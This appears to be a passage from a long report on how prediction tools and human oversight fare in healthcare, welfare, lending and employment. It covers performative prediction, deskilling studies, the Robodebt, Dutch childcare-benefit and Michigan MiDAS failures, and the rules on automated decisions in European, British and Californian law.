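| Treat patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

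A useful tool can therefore seem to lose its accuracy. Suppose a tool rates 100 of 200 patients as high-risk, and 50 of them return to hospital after discharge, compared with 30 of the other 100. The tool's AUC is 0.60. Staff then follow up with the high-risk patients, and only 30 of them return. The AUC drops to 0.50, no better than guessing, so a hospital that judged the tool by its AUC would stop using it, even though it helped prevent 20 readmissions.

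Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because a hospital that stopped radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours would spare those patients the side effects without changing survival or calibration. Still, in this setting, steady calibration is evidence that the tool has not improved the outcome it predicts.

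Hospitals rarely treat everyone alike before they adopt a model, so most can't look up their case in the table. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful rules whose AUC rose even when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups.

### What retraining does

The usual remedy for outdated predictions is to retrain the model on newer records. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would now correctly predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But the hospital would keep withholding treatment from them, so their survival rate would stay at 30%. The model's average squared error would even be lower than when everyone got treatment (0.21 instead of 0.23), because an outcome with a 30% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

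In 2020, Juan Perdomo and other researchers named the general problem performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning minimises the expected loss over a fixed population. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the work since then, explain that the loss should instead be an average over the population that the model itself helps to create. For a model $h$, this performative risk is

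$$PR(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(h)}\big[L(h(X),Y)\big],$$

where $D(h)$ is the distribution of facts and outcomes once an agency uses $h$. The model appears twice because changing it alters both the predictions and the data on which to judge them.

Repeated retraining can at best find a stable model $h_S$, which is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

$$h_S=\arg\min_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(h_S)}\big[L(h(X),Y)\big].$$

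A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk, because each round of retraining fits the model to the latest data without accounting for the data a different model would have produced. A model with low performative risk can also harm people, as the radiotherapy rule did when it reduced prediction error by causing more patients to die.

Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. A decision threshold can violate the second condition. Suppose a hospital follows up with patients whose predicted risk of readmission is above 40%. Follow-up lowers the high-risk group's readmission rate from 50% to 30%, the same as other patients' rate. The retrained model then predicts 30% for everyone, so staff stop following up with anyone. The high-risk group's rate returns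 to 50%, and the next model flags the group again. The hospital could avoid this cycle by recording who got follow-up and predicting each patient's risk without it, as long as some similar patients didn't get follow-up.

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can stabilize even where predictions strongly influence outcomes. In the paper's basic model, the average outcome for people with recorded facts $x$ is $s(x)+\beta h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the prediction, $s(x)$ is the part of the average outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the prediction's influence.

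Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default because of their own circumstances. The lender charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are riskier, so each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a percentage point to the default rate. If the lender predicts 10%, then 15% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 20%. The prediction is then perfectly calibrated, but half of the risk it measures comes from the lender's own pricing.

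If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the predictions in this model keep growing. Hardt proves that penalizing large predictions can prevent this. With squared loss and a penalty of $\delta h(x)^2$, retraining converges whenever $|\beta|<1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty always works. But the resulting scores are no longer calibrated. With $\delta=1$, the lender's predictions settle at 6.7%, half the actual default rate of 13.3%. Fewer borrowers default than before because they pay less interest.

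A prediction may also influence some people more than others. Suppose two borrowers would each have a 10% risk if the lender did not raise their rates. If $\beta$ is 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other, who can more easily afford high interest, their scores settle at 20% and 12.5% without a penalty.

Two rounds of retraining are enough to estimate $\beta$ in Hardt's basic model. The lender's prediction rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, so the estimate is 2.5/5, or 0.5. The lender could then work out the original 10%. This works only if nothing else changed between the two rounds, so a recession during that time would make the estimate unreliable. Offering a lower rate to randomly chosen borrowers would be more reliable.

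### People who change to get a better score

People may also change their behaviour when they learn what affects their score. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The number of books was predictive because it reflected how much a family valued knowledge, and buying more books doesn't change that. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge to get follow-up care.

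Such behaviour can harm people who report their circumstances honestly. Suppose a lender has 100 loan applicants with low credit-card balances, of whom 5% default, and 100 with high balances, of whom 15% default. Half of those with high balances then move their debt to an account that the lender can't see. The group that appears to have low balances now has 150 people and a default rate of 8.3%. After the model is retrained, applicants whose balances really are low get a worse score than their 5% default rate justifies.

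Some changes of behaviour are welcome, since an applicant who pays off debt probably becomes less likely to default. Lenders can encourage such changes by basing predictions on facts that people can't easily alter without lowering their risk, such as a year of payments instead of the balance on one day. The examples of the family and the patient are hypothetical, and it is unclear how often people try to influence their scores in these ways.

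### Reliance that grows or fades

Staff may follow a new score cautiously at first and routinely a year later, or they may stop looking at it. In Virginia, for example, the sentencing tool's influence on judges declined over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

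They propose measuring four effects. In this invented example, researchers compare groups of doctors six months after some of them started using a tool.

| Use of the tool | Correct diagnoses in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time in month six | 80% |
| Throughout | 76% |
| Until month six, when they lose it | 66% |

The immediate effect of getting the tool is a gain of 10 percentage points (80 − 70). The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of 4 points (76 − 80). Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 6 points from using the tool throughout instead of never. The skilling effect is the change in unaided performance, a loss of 4 points (66 − 70).

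Doctors may benefit less from a prediction tool over time because they follow it too readily or because they have started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. If a tool does harm at first but helps later, staff should practise with it before using it on real cases.

Many trials randomise individual cases, so the same person decides some with the tool and others without it. In the example, such a trial could compare 76% with 66%, which would suggest a gain of 10 percentage points when the real gain is 6. The Wisconsin bail trial randomised one judge's cases this way. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that seeing recommendations in some cases affected the judge's decisions in later ones, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

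Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising the decision makers instead. Some always have the tool and some never do, while others start or stop using it at staggered times. Comparing these groups gives all four effects. A trial with five periods would need at least ten decision makers, one for each schedule, and far more for precise results. The design also assumes that decision makers don't influence one another, so a hotline would have to randomise whole teams.

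### Whether people lose their skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. In procedures without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

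A doctor who gets used to waiting for software to mark growths might search less actively without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved across the image less when software marked growths. But Zhou also notes that the patients in the two periods differed, and that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which could strongly affect how many growths they find. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in detection, but the periods may have differed in other ways.

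*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that two secondary measures didn't decline significantly, but neither measure is strong evidence against the main result. The number of adenomas per patient fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The main measure fell by nearly the same proportion. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of almost half. A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in patients or a seasonal pattern could explain the result.

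Later studies have not found a lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used similar software, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
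|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' performance may have dipped only while they were still using the software on other days, which would point to a temporary habit instead of a lost skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have relied little on the software, since it didn't improve their results when it was on. The inexperienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

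*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a three-year study at a single centre, where half of the examination rooms had computer-aided detection software. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve, though three years of practice could also explain this.

The Polish researchers now call their study hypothesis-generating. They also point out that if doctors do worse than usual without the software during a trial, the trial will exaggerate the software's benefit, as in the example with 76% and 66%. A review of 20 trials estimated that such software raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, which could be too high for this reason.

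AI assistance may affect people who are still learning differently from experts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a small retrospective study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), found that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies. But general-purpose assistance had less encouraging results in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In one experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help with some of the problems. When those 191 later worked without help, they did worse and gave up more often than the others.

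*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people played a board game better with AI help, but once they played alone they had no reliable advantage over people who had never had help. They still rated their success at playing alone higher than the other group rated theirs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed, though weaker players may also have been more likely to ask.

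Detection software and an assistant that gives complete answers may affect learning differently. A marker on the screen shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to judge what it marks. Someone who asks an assistant for the answer and copies it gets no practice. None of these experiments involved judges or caseworkers, but the results are a reason to let new hotline staff assess some reports before they see a score. The workers in Allegheny County who noticed wrong scores had learned the job before the tool existed.

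### What to monitor besides accuracy

American and European medicines regulators call for monitoring after a model enters use, but their guidance, which van Amsterdam and colleagues examined, focuses on how well the model predicts. Such monitoring would not reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example. A hospital should also track patients' outcomes, separately for each group whose treatment the tool might change. It would then notice that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours had fallen from 50% to 30%.

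A comparison over time can still mislead, because other treatments or the mix of patients may have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial in which randomly chosen doctors have access to the model and others don't. An agency could continue a small comparison like this after the initial trial. This would also help with retraining, since cases decided without the tool provide data on outcomes that its predictions didn't influence.

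Small comparisons detect only large effects. If the hospital randomised individual patients, it would need about 90 patients with fast-growing tumours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 30%. To detect a fall to 48%, it would need nearly 10,000 in each group. Randomising doctors would take even more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If the tool clearly helps, people in the comparison group miss its benefit. The agency could then shrink that group, or give everyone the tool and randomise only changes to it.

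Agencies should also monitor the quality of overrides, not just their number. Staff may override a tool less often because they have learned that it is usually right, or because they have stopped thinking about its advice. To find out which, an agency can check in a sample of cases whether staff still accept correct advice and reject wrong advice as often as they did a year earlier. For bail decisions, the agency would need old cases with known outcomes.

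In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit results with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. They argue that some loss of skill can be harmless if doctors use the freed attention for other work, such as examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. The loss becomes unsafe if nobody can take over when the software fails or notice when it is wrong. A hospital could test doctors' unaided skills on recorded examinations with known findings, without exposing patients to worse care. The test should include growths that the software misses, since doctors have to find those unaided even when the software is on.

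## Authority, appeal and legal duties

Doctors or caseworkers who keep their skills still can't prevent a wrong prediction from determining a decision if they have no time to investigate it or no authority to reject it. Employers usually control that time and authority, and legislators have begun to set minimum standards for both.

### What a reviewer needs

Faas and colleagues describe four conditions that Sterz and other researchers consider necessary for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. The person must know enough to recognise a problem and be able to act on it. They must also have self-control, which an exhausted person may lack, and want to do the job properly. A well-trained reviewer who can't change the outcome doesn't meet all four conditions, and neither does a senior reviewer who doesn't know what the tool leaves out.

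In decisions about people, a reviewer's most useful knowledge is usually information the tool doesn't have, such as the allegations that helped Allegheny County's hotline workers notice wrong scores. Before launching a tool, an agency can take a few typical cases and list the information the reviewer will have that the model won't. If the list is empty, the review will probably add little besides delay.

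Finding such facts takes time. Suppose a reviewer has 60 cases in a seven-hour day, reading a file takes five minutes, and phoning a school or an employer takes twenty. Reading the files takes five hours, which leaves time for six calls. That is enough if one case in ten needs a call, but not if half do.

Training should include cases in which the tool is known to be wrong. A trainer might use 40 old cases, 10 of them with wrong recommendations, and count how many of the 10 a trainee catches and how many of the other 30 the trainee wrongly changes. Both counts matter, since someone who rejects every recommendation catches all ten errors. The errors should be of the kinds the tool really makes, because obvious nonsense is too easy to spot. General AI training may not be enough. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed it, and errors in the advice still led to worse diagnoses.

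Reviewers may have the formal power to override a system but seldom use it. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process, but that doesn't show whether any of them did. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year.

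Staff are less likely to override a tool if doing so means even a little extra work, such as filling in a form, or if they know a manager will blame them for a bad override but excuse a mistake made by following the tool. An agency can make overrides less risky for staff by promising not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override that turns out badly, and by not setting a target for how often staff agree with the tool.

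Recorded reasons help the agency check overrides later only if they are specific, because nobody can test whether "professional judgement" predicts anything. If staff have to give reasons only when they override, agreeing becomes the easier choice. The agency could ask for a one-sentence reason whether staff agree or override, or ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where staff agreed.

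### Appeals and the facts nobody recorded

Often only the person affected by a decision knows the fact that would reveal an error. For example, a defendant's score may have risen because he missed two court dates, but he knows that he was in hospital on both days, even if nothing in the file mentions it. A careful reviewer with every available record could not discover this, but the defendant can report it in an appeal. Appeals therefore give the agency information as well as protecting the person.

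People can appeal a decision about them only if they know it was made and why. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that a general explanation of how a system works may not help someone understand what happened in their own case. If the defendant is told only that the tool "considers past behaviour", he has nothing to dispute, so he needs to be told which two dates counted against him. He also needs a way to submit evidence and a person who can change the decision before the harm is done, since a six-month appeal is of little use if he spends those months in jail.

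Appeals are a poor measure of how often a tool errs. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 5% of the others, the agency gets 60 + 40 = 100 appeals. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, dividing the 60 successful appeals by the 1,000 refusals gives an error rate of 6%, when the true rate is 20%. The 60% success rate among appeals overstates the error rate.

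Some errors never lead to an appeal. Applicants who wrongly receive a loan don't complain, and a child left with an abuser usually can't. People with little money, time or command of the language may also give up. An agency should therefore re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should search its records for similar cases, because the tool has probably made the same mistake in them.

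Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan gave people some way to object to an automated accusation, but the errors continued for years. In all three places, the people accused had to do most of the work of finding the mistakes. Only the Dutch system is known to have used a learned model.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare agency wanted to find people who had under-reported their income while receiving benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. From 2015, the agency divided that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

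Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight over the whole year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, using this average makes it look as if the agency overpaid her by $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, when she owes nothing.

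Staff had used tax data before, but mainly as a reason to investigate. The online version of the scheme, introduced in 2016, asked people to explain the difference and could raise a debt from the average if they didn't. This reversed the burden of proof, because the agency no longer had to show that someone owed money, and the person had to find payslips from years earlier to show that they didn't. In an earlier phase, staff handled cases by hand but could use the same averaging, so having a person involved did not fix the error.

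The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal also ruled against debts based on averaging. The agency did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not learn of them. The scheme ended only after legal-aid lawyers took cases to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court later approved a settlement, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

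Individual appeals exposed the error, but the agency treated each ruling as settling only one person's case, even though it was evidence against the whole method.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents an allowance towards childcare, used a model to look for fraud. The model learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials got no information about why a score was high.

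The authority also inferred guilt from association. When it suspected a childminding agency of fraud, it could stop the allowance of every family that used the agency. Parents then had to prove that they were entitled to the money, often without learning which document was missing.

A small gap in the evidence could ruin a family financially. Suppose a family has childcare costs of €10,000, receives an allowance of €8,000, and can document only €1,800 of the €2,000 it was supposed to pay itself. The authority could demand the whole €8,000 back because of the missing €200, owing to how officials and judges interpreted the law. A perfect risk model would have changed which families officials examined, but the demands would have been just as harsh.

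Parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. An appeal can correct a factual error, but it doesn't protect people from a bad rule if the judges consider themselves bound by it. Persistent parents and their lawyer, a 2017 report by the National Ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the problem. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament, the courts and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

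### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with wage records from employers. One method, similar to Robodebt's, spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of the quarter could appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The system then treated the mismatch as deliberate misreporting.

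The system sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer in time, or gave certain answers, the system recorded fraud. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take it from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money, after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

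The agency's own later review covered cases decided with and without staff.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff may have caught some errors, but the two sets of cases probably differed in other ways, so we can't credit staff with the whole difference. A human check that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is far from adequate.

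A state audit, a federal lawsuit and appeals by people with legal help exposed the mistakes. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process.

### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the text as Britain adopted it. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still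 ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an employer could have someone click "approve" on every recommendation. According to SmarterArticles, Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", in which a person does little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. European data protection authorities narrowed the loophole with guidelines that require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

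In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused credit. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. Under the ruling, how the lender uses the score matters more than who signs the refusal letter. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A score that a lender treated as one fact among many would not be a decision in this sense. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a mobile-phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

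Regulators do enforce Article 22. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers when it suspected fraud or their ratings fell too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Some drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a person should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

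The EU's AI Act regulates the tools themselves and classes many of those used for hiring, credit, benefits and criminal justice as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above. Organisations should check which date is in force.

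Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act applies even if a person makes every decision. Under Article 86, people affected by a decision based on many of the AI systems it covers can ask what role the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were.

Article 14 also requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty to create awareness falls on the developer, but psychological research suggests that automation bias also depends on motivation and working conditions, which the developer doesn't control. They also doubt that the duty is enforceable, because it is hard to prove that someone relied too much on a tool when nobody knows the right answer. Testing reviewers on cases with known errors would partly solve this, because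 it would show whether an agency's reviewers tend to miss errors, though not why one of them made a particular decision.

Awareness may also be a weak remedy. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals were warned but still followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one.

### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make most such decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),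 describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the most detailed test so far. The reviewer should look at the decision while it can still change, and should have both the ability to influence it and the authority to alter it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The draft also advises organisations to record how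 the person was involved. In November 2026, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The same Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An official who had that opportunity but never used it would be enough to meet the standard. Michigan's staff, or the supervisors at the Baltimore warehouse, might easily have met it.

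Many employers seem to fall short of the stricter standard. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO reviewed more than 30 employers' use of automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

The safeguards in Article 22C of the British rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a person refuses an application after a proper review, the applicant has no right under that article to contest the refusal, even though the reviewer may have relied on the same wrong record as the tool. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other laws will often require transparency and review anyway, particularly in the public sector. Article 22 of the GDPR also leaves out decisions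 that a person has properly reviewed. Letting people appeal any significant decision in which a score played a part would be a better way to find errors.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, recommends a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These recommendations to the government don't change the current rules. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's view that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This goes further than the ICO's draft, because a reviewer can have full authority and still let the score shape their view. One way to meet this standard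 would be for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the score. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time they have.

### California's rule for dismissals

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the system's output with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, examples of the worker's work or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading or incomplete, the employer can't use it. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes the corroboration step as an independent investigation.

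This puts the burden of proof on the employer, the opposite of what happened in Australia and Michigan. If an Australian official had needed a payslip or an employer's statement before raising a debt, the woman in the Robodebt example would probably never have received a demand.

Its weakness is that the supporting information may come from the same source as the recommendation. Suppose a warehouse system wrongly records a worker as idle because his scanner often loses its connection. The system recommends dismissal, and the reviewer finds three earlier warnings in his personnel file. If the system also generated those warnings from the same scanner, they don't corroborate the recommendation. A conversation with the worker or a colleague would be better evidence.

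SmarterArticles notes other limits of the Act. Workers receive a notice only after the employer has acted, though they can then request a description of the data. They can't sue under the Act, because only public authorities can enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. An employer may also claim that it didn't rely "primarily" on the system, which a worker who received no notice will find hard to dispute.

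Here is how the tests compare.

| Law | Test of human involvement | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority decides, without drawing strongly on an automated score | For automated decisions, usually human intervention and a chance to contest |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A competent, trained person can override the system | An explanation of the system's role |
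| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | For automated decisions, information, human intervention and a chance to respond and contest |
| California, SB 947 | A reviewer finds other information that supports the output | Notice after the decision and, on request, a description of the data |

The AI Act mainly regulates what reviewers are able to do, while California requires them to find corroborating evidence. California's requirement is easier to check, because an inspector can ask to see the evidence. But it covers only discipline and dismissal, where there is normally something to corroborate. A bail judge can corroborate the facts behind a prediction about what a defendant will do next month, but not the prediction itself.

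None of these tests requires reviewers to catch errors. An agency could pass them all with staff who are trained and authorised and who find other evidence, but who still approve most of the tool's mistakes.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he considers such rules both ineffective and harmful.

1. The rules let an agency use a risky tool on the condition that a person oversees it.
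2. Research shows that people can't reliably do what the condition requires, such as telling which recommendations are wrong.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the danger in place, but it makes the tool look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools that they should have rejected.
4. When the tool does harm, the blame falls on the person overseeing it, while the people who built it and chose it escape.

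The argument depends mostly on its second step, for which the evidence is mixed. The evidence supports that step well for people who have only the information the tool uses, and for the many bail judges whose overrides were no better than random. It supports the step less well for the Allegheny and Colorado hotlines, where workers had useful information of their own. The argument is therefore strongest against laws that rely on oversight without requiring evidence that it works in the particular case. Most of the laws in the table are of this kind.

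A weak human check may be better than none, since Michigan's findings were wrong less often when staff had some involvement. Green argues that comparing a weak check with none leaves out the tools that agencies would never have adopted without the promise of a human check. That effect is plausible but hard to measure, and Australia and Michigan adopted systems that accused people automatically without needing that promise.

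In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish described the fourth step as a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, but this protects the system and its makers instead of the operator. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation that had confused them.

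The same can happen to a manager who signs a dismissal letter with only two minutes to decide, even though the vendor built the model and another department set the threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found a similar problem between companies. It says large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot or prevent harm. More powerful people are sometimes held responsible too. The Dutch cabinet resigned, and Australia's Royal Commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name, but in both cases this took years and a public inquiry.

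### Oversight by institutions

Green proposes reviewing the tool before anyone uses it. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then examine the proposal and could reject it. For a child-protection score, the evidence might be a trial like Colorado's. An agency with only a training manual and an override button would fail the review.

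According to Crick, Johann Laux argues that whether oversight is real or ceremonial depends on the reviewer's institution, including its incentives and capacity. Crick also reports that the Joint Committee wants high-risk systems to require prior approval and oversight by an independent body.

Institutions can also fail to act on legal warnings. An internal legal review raised a warning before Robodebt launched, but the officials who received it wanted the savings and went ahead anyway. An outside body that could refuse approval and had to publish its reasons would have been harder to ignore. Requiring such approval would also slow down useful tools, so it makes most sense for decisions that can take away someone's liberty, children or income.

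Reviewers can't foresee every problem before a system is used, so someone also has to monitor it in use. A framework by Gaube and colleagues, from a 2025 seminar of researchers in law, psychology and computer science, divides this work into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in a patient's scan report. In systemic oversight, someone looks at many cases together and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital officer orders retraining based on reports from patients.

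At the systemic layer, auditors can find errors that no single reviewer could. Suppose a recruitment tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 40% of equally qualified Black applicants. A recruiter who sees 20 of each would expect about 10 and 8 recommendations, a difference that could easily be chance. An auditor who sees 2,000 of each would expect about 1,000 and 800, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Like the recruiter, each participant in the University of Washington experiment saw too few applicants to distinguish such a gap from chance.

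Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is a better standard than whether a qualified person was present, and it partly answers Green's criticism, because an agency would have to measure the result. They also acknowledge much of it, warning that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. However, they offer a framework for organising oversight and do not test whether agencies that adopt it do less harm.

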